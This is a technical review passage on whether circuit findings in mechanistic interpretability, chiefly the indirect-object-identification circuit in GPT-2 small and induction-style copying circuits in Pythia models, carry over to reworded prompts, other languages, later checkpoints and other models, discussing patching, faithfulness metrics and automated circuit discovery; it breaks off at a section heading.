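# When circuit findings in language models carry over to new prompts, new data and later checkpoints

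## What a circuit finding claims, and what it would mean for it to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Training sets the model's weights, many billions of numbers in current systems, but nobody writes down the procedure the model ends up following. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that procedure by studying the model's internals. Much of this research concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence or choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

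Researchers usually find a circuit using a few dozen to a few thousand short prompts, in one model, at one point in its training. The finding then tends to be given a general name, such as "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit". Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) criticise this habit in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Whether the finding also holds for other prompts, after more training, or in another model is a separate empirical question. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give a practical reason to ask it in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*: most deployed models go through further training, while most circuit studies examine a single snapshot from the end of pretraining.

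### The model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results back into it. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each earlier position a weight and copies information from the positions with high weights, which it is said to "attend to". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block transforms the information at each position separately.

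Both kinds of component only ever add to the stream, so its content at layer ℓ is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the initial encoding of the tokens. After the last layer the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

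Researchers can study circuits because each component's input is a sum. The input splits into separate contributions from everything upstream, and researchers can draw an arrow, or edge, for each one. The model becomes a graph with heads and MLP blocks as its nodes. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a standard test subject in the field, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges between its nodes. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Some studies use smaller nodes, such as single neurons, but define circuits in the same way.

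### Indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give the standard example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and things, and scored the model by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

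A person could solve the task in three steps: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that a set of 26 attention heads carries out these steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads usually continue repeated sequences by finding an earlier copy of the current token and looking at what followed it. Here the rest of the circuit uses their output as another sign that "John" is repeated. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) act at the last token of the prompt, where they read the signal from the second "John" and use it to turn the name-mover heads' attention away from both Johns. The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

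The remaining heads fall into three classes. Previous-token heads provide input to the induction heads, negative name-mover heads make the right answer less likely, and backup name-mover heads do little until the regular ones are disabled.

The three-step description simplifies the mechanism. S-inhibition heads transmit both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and in the experiments the position mattered more. Rewording a prompt in a way that moves the names could therefore disrupt the heads even if the three-step description still fits the sentence. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task at all when every MLP block after the first is removed.

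Wang and colleagues tested one change of input. They reasoned that the circuit depends on detecting a duplicated name, so they added a middle sentence that repeated the indirect object too ("Mary had a good day"). The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. An extra mention of the subject did not have this effect. Knowing the circuit led them to this weakness, though they concede that a person could have found it without the circuit. They also saw that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit does not cover.

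### Patching: necessary, sufficient, and for which prompts

The evidence for such claims is causal. Activation patching, the basic experiment, takes three runs. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the ordinary prompt and saves every internal activation. In the corrupted run, the prompt keeps its form but loses the information of interest; Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name was a duplicate. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in one of the two prompts again, replaces a chosen component's activations with those saved from the other prompt, and lets everything downstream recompute. The change in logit difference measures what the component contributed. Path patching is a finer version that sends the replaced values only to selected downstream components.

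Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching, noising and denoising, which test different claims. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B give it the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the answer, but denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising A is enough to restore the answer, and noising A has no effect because B still supplies the right signal.

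The second arrangement occurs in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads did the copying instead. Someone testing only for necessity would have concluded that the name-mover heads hardly matter.

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the original and corrupted prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find. If the corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver instead of John, both prompts contain a repeated name, and the experiment locates where the model represents who the indirect object is. If it makes a third person the giver, no name is repeated, and the experiment can locate where the model detects repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a patching result supports conclusions only about the prompts used. On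 that reading, claiming that a finding transfers always requires a further experiment or assumption.

### Faithfulness

Researchers test a circuit by running it alone. They ablate all other components, which means removing their contributions, and see how much of the behaviour survives. They may set the unwanted activations to zero, replace them with an average over many prompts (mean ablation), or replace them with values from a corrupted prompt (resample ablation). Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, and their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, coming within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56.

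Hanna and colleagues use a ratio that also takes account of the corrupted prompts:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where b is the full model's score on clean prompts, b′ its score on corrupted ones, and m the score of the circuit. For their version of IOI, b is 3.80 and b′ is 0.03, so a circuit that scored 3.20 would have a faithfulness of 0.84. The ideal is 1. The ratio can exceed 1 when a circuit omits components that work against the right answer, and this counts as a fault, because the circuit then outperforms the model that it should explain.

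The two formulas can give very different results. On a task where GPT-2 small must name the country for a given capital, Hanna and colleagues report a clean score of 6.12 and a corrupted score of −6.72. A circuit with a logit difference of zero gives the right and wrong countries equal logits. Its faithfulness is 0% as a share of the clean score but 52% by the normalised ratio.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the ablation is done as well as on the formula. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into any ablation, including the size of the nodes, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, and the token positions affected. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices. Changing these choices substantially changed the score for the same circuit.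 Makou and colleagues stress a related choice, between edge-level and source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the discovery method selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any selected component, which inflates the circuit's score.

Mean ablation hides a circuit's dependence on the rest of the model, which matters for transfer. Averaging activations over a set of prompts keeps whatever is constant across them and removes whatever varies. Wang and colleagues averaged separately within each sentence template, so the rest of the model still supplied the template's grammar while the circuit handled the names. The circuit's 87% score was measured with that outside help.

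A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. If it contained everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that violate this and found some that left the circuit's and the model's logit differences 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original effect. So the IOI circuit, probably the most carefully studied one, reproduces the behaviour well but still misses a good deal of what the model can use when other heads are removed. Barez and colleagues say a circuit usually explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

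### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, working back from the output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works from the output towards the input, one edge at a time. It replaces each edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the output probabilities shift. If the shift is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. However, its results depend on the threshold and the corrupted prompts, and in one case they changed with the order in which the algorithm visited the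 edges.

ACDC runs the model again for every edge, which takes a lot of compute in larger models. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch instead. It multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which measures how steeply the score responds to small changes in the activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this to all the edges of a model at once, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every edge, and the researcher keeps the edges with the highest estimates.

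A gradient is a local slope, so the estimate goes wrong where the slope is flat at the clean prompt but the score changes further along. Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG averages the slope over several steps (they use five) between the corrupted and the clean input. The resulting circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six of their main tasks. On IOI, however, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 under the logit-difference measure, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8. The search method can therefore affect the quality of the circuit even when the model and prompts are the same.

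The same estimate works for single units inside an MLP block. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as the 1% of such units with the highest scores. Such a circuit is a set of units with no edges between them, which makes it a looser object than the IOI circuit.

### Overlap, and overlap by chance

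The most common way to compare two circuits is Jaccard overlap, the number of elements they share divided by the number found in either. If one circuit has 20 heads, another has 30, and they share 10, then there are 40 distinct heads and the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. A circuit of 10 heads that lies wholly inside a circuit of 40 also scores 0.25, so you can't tell from the score alone whether two circuits partly overlap or one contains the other.

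Two large sets of nodes overlap substantially by chance. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in total. Two random sets of 78 share 39 nodes on average and together cover 117, so their overlap (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either set) is 0.33. For random sets of 125 nodes, the overlap is about 0.67, while for sets that each hold 1% of a model's units, it is about 0.005. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore no more than chance would produce for two circuits that each take up half the model, but far above chance for two that each take up 1% of it.

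Hanna and colleagues account for chance overlap with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that two random draws of given sizes share at least a given number of elements. This is a modest test because it treats all components as equally likely to appear, when some are useful for almost every task. The edge from the input to the first MLP block, for example, is often crucial. In their results, every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.25, including pairs with no evident connection. Overlap with an unrelated task is therefore a harder and more informative baseline than overlap between random draws.

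### Four things that might transfer

"The circuit transfers" can mean at least four things: that the same components take part in the new setting, that the original subgraph, unchanged, is still faithful there, that the model carries out the same algorithm, or that an intervention, such as switching off a particular head, changes the output by the same amount.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit, and found that its faithfulness was 0%. They also tested circuits on each other's tasks. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a thing's category ("diamonds, and other" calls for "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had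 a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) accordingly reports structural overlap (shared edges) and functional overlap (how well one task's circuit works on another task) separately.

Faithfulness does not prove a shared algorithm either. The category circuit was much larger than the others, and it was also moderately faithful on subject–verb agreement and on a test of gender bias. This does not show that GPT-2 small inflects verbs by looking up categories, because a large enough subgraph contains much of what other tasks require. De Varda and colleagues say they can measure whether two kinds of problem engage the same units but cannot infer what those units compute. To establish the algorithm, researchers have to test the role of each component,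 as Wang and colleagues did when they checked that name-mover heads copy names in general. The name a head attended to was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two circuits can also share an algorithm without sharing components, since different heads can carry out the same steps.

The size of an effect is the least likely of the four to transfer. A name-mover head may do exactly the same job in two settings, yet switching it off will have little effect where backup heads compensate and a large effect where they don't. Summary scores can hide such differences. Barez and colleagues propose a measure of consistency across paraphrases, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the effect's variance to its mean square. If an intervention shifts the logit difference by 2 on one wording and by 1 on another, the measure is 0.9, which suggests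 stability even though the effect has halved.

Which of the four matters depends on how the finding will be used. A scientist who wants to know how language models track names may need only the algorithm to transfer. An engineer who plans to suppress a behaviour by disabling certain heads needs those same heads to matter, and by about as much as before.

### Three kinds of change

The setting can change in three ways. The mildest is to run the same weights on new prompts. Every head is then unchanged, and all four comparisons are well defined. If the circuit fails on the new prompts, the original description was too broad, since the model itself has not changed.

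The weights can also change through further training. Developers pretrain a base model to predict text, then adjust its weights in post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example requests with good answers. This is often followed by preference optimisation, where methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) make the preferred of two answers more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A head keeps its address, meaning its layer and head number, through all of these stages. For example, head 9 in layer 9 is one of the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. After fine-tuning, a researcher could still run the old subgraph with that head in it, but the head's weights would be different and it might do something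 different. Shared addresses are therefore weaker evidence of transfer here than when only the prompts change.

Finally, the finding may have to hold in a different model. Head 9 in layer 9 of one model has no particular counterpart in another, so researchers must match components by what they do. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that a small set of heads again directly influenced the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. The idea that separately trained models arrive at the same features and circuits is called universality.

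In practice, the kinds of change occur together. A post-trained chat model has new weights and normally receives its prompts in a conversation format that the base model never used. If a circuit works in the base model but fails in the chat model, either change could be the cause, unless the experimenter holds one of them fixed. Causal inference has a formal theory, called transportability, of when an effect measured in one population holds in another, and it starts by separating such differences.

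## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 on reworded prompts

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does much worse at indirect object identification when a sentence repeats both names, but they did not establish how their circuit behaves on such sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

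### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

Nainani and colleagues used two new kinds of prompt. The indirect object appears twice in a DoubleIO prompt and three times in a TripleIO prompt. The subject appears twice in both, as in the ordinary task. A DoubleIO prompt would be "John and Mary went to the store, Mary was tired, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is still "Mary".

The published three-step algorithm cannot choose a name in this sentence, because it drops every name that occurs twice, and both names do. A model that followed the steps exactly would choose at random, and its logit difference would average about zero. Nainani and colleagues measured the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

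| Prompts | Mentions of the indirect object | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

GPT-2's preference for the right name shrinks with each extra mention of that name, and two extra mentions remove nearly two-thirds of the margin. The three steps can't be the whole procedure, because they would leave no margin.

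The circuit's logit difference is slightly higher on TripleIO prompts than on ordinary ones, even though the extra mentions of the indirect object lower the full model's. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so a faithful circuit would score close to 1, and this one scores 2.586. The circuit therefore doesn't explain why the extra mentions hurt the model.

A ratio like this can mislead when the model's own score is small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extremely poor faithfulness scores on individual prompts often come from the metric, because the scores get worse as the model's behaviour gets weaker. The shrinking denominator accounts for part of the 2.586, but subtracting the scores shows the same shift. The circuit scores 0.37 below the model on ordinary prompts and 1.95 above it on TripleIO.

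### S2 hacking

Nainani and colleagues call the cause "S2 hacking", after S2, the usual label for the subject's second mention. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, a node is an attention head at one token position. The duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated names, belong to the circuit only at S2, the second "John" in the example. When experimenters run the circuit alone, they replace these heads' output at every other position with an average.

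In the full model, the duplicate-token heads work at every position, so they mark both Mary and John as repeated at the second occurrence of each name. The S-inhibition heads attend to both positions and therefore make the name-mover heads attend less to both names. This removes much of the right answer's lead over the wrong one.

In the isolated circuit, an average replaces the duplicate-token heads' output at the second "Mary", so only John is still marked as repeated. The S-inhibition heads respond to that signal by making the name-mover heads attend less to John, and the circuit favors "Mary" over "John" about as strongly as it does on an ordinary prompt. Nainani and colleagues traced the effect through duplicate-token head 3.0 (head 0 of layer 3), induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6.

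The circuit therefore beats the model because of information that the experimenters supply and the model doesn't use. To decide which positions to keep, the experimenters must know which name is the subject, and when both names repeat, knowing the subject amounts to knowing the answer. This problem doesn't show up on ordinary prompts because only one name repeats in them, so keeping the heads only at S2 discards no competing signal.

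### Searching again on the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues also repeated the circuit search on each variant and found the same 26 nodes both times. The original circuit has 110 edges, the DoubleIO circuit has 120, and the TripleIO circuit has 130. The edge overlap with the original is 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, as expected if both new circuits keep all 110 original edges. The added edges bring further input to heads that were already in the circuit. Chance can't explain the match in nodes, since two random sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small's 144 would share about five.

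On this basis Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises "surprisingly well". That conclusion is fair for the components, because the original 26 heads are a reliable guide to where GPT-2 handles names in all three kinds of prompt. It doesn't hold for the fixed subgraph, whose faithfulness goes from 0.895 to 2.586, or for the three-step algorithm, which gives no answer on prompts that the model usually gets right. The published circuit would lead someone to predict a confident right answer on TripleIO, where GPT-2 favours the right answer by only a thin margin.

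Even the perfect match in nodes should be read with care. The figure of 26 is the number of heads in the original circuit, so the comparison may have been by head. Such a comparison would miss a head that now also acts at the second "Mary", which matters because S2 hacking is entirely about positions.

The rediscovered circuits aren't especially faithful either. They score 0.765 on DoubleIO and 0.778 on TripleIO, where the ideal value is 1. The TripleIO score is much closer to the ideal than the old circuit's 2.586, but the DoubleIO score is only slightly closer than the old circuit's 1.285.

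### Failures on ordinary prompts

TripleIO prompts are unusual sentences, and one might excuse a circuit for failing on them. Earlier in 2024, however, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, had shown that the IOI circuit fails badly on some perfectly ordinary ones. They looked for the prompts where circuit and model differ most, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their outputs:

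D = Σ M(t) · log( M(t) / C(t) ), summed over all tokens t,

where M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. D is zero when the two agree completely, and it becomes large when the circuit gives very little probability to a token that the model expects. This is a stricter test than logit difference, because it covers the whole vocabulary and not just the two names.

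Researchers sampled a million pairs of ordinary and corrupted prompts, and replaced everything outside the circuit with values from the corrupted prompt. When both prompts in a pair had the same place and object, the divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's averaged 0.59, and 99% of pairs stayed below 2.49. The worst pair reached 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The worst case for the Greater-Than circuit, which completes year ranges, was only 0.60, about the same as the IOI circuit's average.

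The prompts on which the circuit matches the model worst don't look difficult. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. In all ten of the worst-matched prompts that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the model predicts the right name while the circuit repeats the subject.

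Seven of those ten prompts involve a kiss or a necklace. The two researchers suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive until a romantic object appears. The evidence that romance itself matters is weak, because their dataset has only eight objects and, in a harsher version of the test, "basketball" appeared in the ten worst cases as often as "kiss". In that version, the corrupted prompt could also have a different place and object. The published account gives places and objects no role, so this change shouldn't matter if the account is right. The mean divergence rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. But the Greater-Than circuit's mean also rose, from 0.08 to 2.09, so the increase alone isn't evidence of a gap specific to the IOI circuit.

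They also calculated how many prompts such a test needs. To get an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the divergence, a researcher can sort the results and take the value at the 99.5% mark. 1,736 random prompts are enough for this bound to hold with 99% probability. For the 99.9th percentile, with a smaller margin above the percentile and 99.9% probability, she needs 31,236. These bounds don't limit the divergence on the single worst prompt, and they apply only to prompts drawn from the sampled templates.

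### The errors the circuit doesn't make

GPT-2 sometimes picks the wrong name on ordinary prompts, and a circuit that explains its behaviour should pick the wrong name on those prompts too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They found 884 model errors among 100,000 IOI prompts, then ran the circuit on all 884 and on 10,000 prompts that the model got right.

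The published circuit did very well by the usual standard. Under mean ablation, its normalised faithfulness was 0.956, and it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right. But it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Because there were only two names to choose from, it gave the right answer on the other 84.8%. As with TripleIO, the circuit did the task better than the model. This barely affects average scores, because the model makes errors on fewer than 1% of prompts.

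Automatically found circuits had the same weakness. Under mean ablation they reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, and the best one needed 6,498 edges, a fifth of all the edges in GPT-2 small. In every IOI circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested, the gap remained when they compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse.

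To find what the published circuit was missing, they used a search to add attention heads at particular positions, then tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the circuit towards the subject's name, by an amount that lost the same number of correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

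Most of the newly reproduced errors pass through heads that were already in the original circuit. These heads can make the model's mistakes once they get the input that the original circuit had cut off. Zhang and colleagues fed the S-inhibition heads' changed output from the extended circuit to the original circuit's name-mover heads. This alone produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 errors.

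Part of that input comes from the object. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from the object word with the information from "snack", GPT-2's answer was corrected on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects which name GPT-2 predicts, largely through the S-inhibition heads. This supports the broader half of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suggestion, that objects have an effect the circuit leaves out, but it doesn't show which property of the object is responsible.

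### Tracing one prompt at a time

The same heads seem to get different input from one prompt to the next. Most search methods can't show this, because they average each edge's score over a set of prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which traces a separate circuit for every prompt. It needs one run of the model, with no corrupted prompt and no patching.

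ACC++ begins with the score that decides where a head attends. For a head at token d and an earlier token s, the score is

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s), summed over k,

where x_d and x_s are the contents of the residual stream at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix that depends only on the head's weights. The sum on the right comes from the singular value decomposition of Ω, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts. Each part works as a channel. It has one direction, u_k, for the token doing the attending and another, v_k, for the token attended to, and its strength is σ_k. A channel contributes most when both tokens have a large component along its two directions.

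Because the residual stream is a sum, the score splits further, into one contribution for each earlier component on each channel. Franco and colleagues use the term "signal" for what a component writes along one channel. For each position a head attends to, ACC++ removes signals in order of their effect on the attention weight, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit. ACC++ starts tracing at the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards. The circuit for an IOI prompt in GPT-2 small has about 85 nodes and 154 edges on average.

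Franco and colleagues traced circuits on prompts with 15 different wordings, each in two name orders. In the ABBA order the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), and in the BABA order the subject comes first. They grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2's circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference within them. On the same task, the circuits of Pythia-160M, an open research model of about the same size, formed many smaller groups that followed the wording.

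In GPT-2, the two groups share many signals. The clearest difference is at name-mover head 9.9, which takes part in both but receives very different input. Franco and colleagues examined one representative prompt from each group. In the BABA prompt, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the matching feature at the final "to", which causes head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In the ABBA order, this cue would select the wrong name, since the subject is the second of the pair. The ABBA circuit relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. The split by name order fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the position of the subject's first mention matters more than its identity, since that position is what changes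 between ABBA and BABA.

The descriptions of the signals are less reliable than the groups. A language model wrote them after reading passages where each signal was strong, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals got a description that a second model could reliably tell apart from chance. ACC++ also traces only attention, so when an MLP block writes an important signal, the method doesn't trace what caused it to do so. Because Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model got right, the groups can't explain the errors that Zhang and colleagues studied.

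Nainani and colleagues report one circuit with all its nodes intact, while Franco and colleagues report distinct circuits when only the name order changes. Much of the disagreement comes from what they count. Head 9.9 would count as shared between ABBA and BABA in a list of heads, but a list of signals would show that it performs the same function on different information. At either level of detail, GPT-2 handles a reworded sentence largely by sending new input to the same heads.

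Wu and colleagues scored edges on each prompt with a gradient-based method and also found that IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M depend on the template, so the groups aren't specific to ACC++. But grouping circuits by similarity doesn't show whether a circuit from one group would work on another group's prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested that directly in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote seven variants of IOI that changed the number of people, the syntax, or the names (single letters instead of ordinary names), then found a circuit for each variant and ran it on related ones. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

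In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs transferred in only one direction, and one transferred in neither. In two much larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one and two of the seven pairs, respectively, transferred in both directions. One-way transfer would be expected if the circuit for one variant contained most of the circuit for the other plus additional components, much as the TripleIO circuit appears to contain the original. Rai and colleagues point out that two different mechanisms that share some parts could produce the same result.

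### The same task in four languages

Translation changes a prompt far more than rewording does. Franco and colleagues wrote IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Using ACC++, they confirmed an earlier finding that models use the same components for an IOI prompt and its translation. The signals were less consistent across languages. The circuits grouped first by name order, whatever the language, so some signals must be common to all four languages. Within each name order, the circuits grouped by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing more than the others.

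Circuits also differed more between languages that linguists consider less closely related. Across the six pairs of languages, the average distance between circuits correlated with syntactic distance at 0.83 and with distance in the language family tree at 0.88. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

The correlation rests on only six language pairs, and they aren't independent, because each language appears in three of them. English is also the only non-Romance language, so a difference between its circuits and the rest could alone produce much of the correlation. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. The evidence that the circuits share components across languages is stronger, but a researcher who found the same heads in English and French still couldn't assume that a signal identified in one language would have the same effect in the other.

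## How much a discovered circuit depends on the inputs used to find it

Franco and colleagues traced different IOI circuits in GPT-2 for the two name orders. This difference may come from the search method rather than the model, because a search method also returns two different circuits when researchers run it twice on equivalent prompts. To tell these two sources apart, researchers have to change the inputs while keeping the task fixed. Makou and colleagues did this by varying only how common the words in the prompt are.

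### Copying rare words and common words

In this task, the model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. It must then predict the sixth word. Because the words are unrelated, the model can only succeed by finding the earlier copy and repeating what came next, which is what induction heads usually do. In the corrupted prompts, other words replace the second copy of the five, so nothing repeats.

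Because the Pythia models' training text is public, Makou and colleagues could count how often each word occurs in it. They sorted words into four frequency bands, each covering about a 3.5-fold range, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition they generated three separate datasets, or draws. They ran ACDC on each dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

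The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band, so rare words were hardly more difficult for them. The 70M model did so only 30–67% of the time, which makes its results harder to interpret. In the larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Removing a circuit from its model reduced accuracy to 0.5% or less.

The models seem to handle rare and common words differently. The four larger models had bigger circuits for rare words than for common ones. In the 1.4B model, only 27% of the edges appeared in all five conditions. Circuits found on that model's two rarer frequency bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but those found on the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones.

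However, two circuits from the same band differ almost as much as two from different bands. The first two numeric columns below give the Jaccard overlap between the circuits' edges. The last two give results from an experiment that tested what the differing edges do.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy added on own band | Accuracy added on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
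| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The gap in overlap is small, between 0.013 and 0.032, but statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency does influence which edges ACDC keeps. To test whether the edges found for only one frequency band perform a special computation for that band, Makou and colleagues added them to the core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. If they do, edges found only for rare words, for example, should help mainly on rare words. In the 1.4B model, the added edges helped 97% as much on the other bands as on their own, while the same number of random edges added only 0.010.

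The core alone is incomplete, but several different sets of edges can complete it, including one with no band-specific edges. In every model above 70M, the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap between the core's accuracy and the full circuit's, and none of these edges is band-specific.

### An equivalence class of circuits

Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" and attribute it to redundancy, since a model can often send the same information along several routes. ACDC removes edges one at a time, and each removal changes the measurement for the next edge, so a small difference in the data can decide which of these routes survives. On this account, each run returns one member of an equivalence class, a set of subgraphs that differ in structure but do the same job.

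The three draws within a band support this. In the 1.4B model, only 21–27% of the edges recurred in all three circuits from the same band. Yet when Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on data from another draw, it was about as accurate as on the data used to find it. The average ratio of the two accuracies ranged from 0.990 to 1.017 across the five models.

It is less clear whether the model itself uses several routes at once. Unstable searches and several equally good small circuits would explain most of these results even if it doesn't. To show redundancy in the model, researchers would have to disable several of the alternative circuits together and compare the damage with that from disabling each one alone.

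Source-level evaluation would have hidden all of this, because it keeps every outgoing connection of any selected component. In the 1.4B model, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 under edge-level evaluation and about 0.97 under source-level evaluation, which is 85 percentage points higher. In the 70M model, source-level accuracy was 22 points higher. The extra connections make the incomplete core look complete, so an experimenter can't find out what the remaining edges add.

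### Could the test have missed a real difference?

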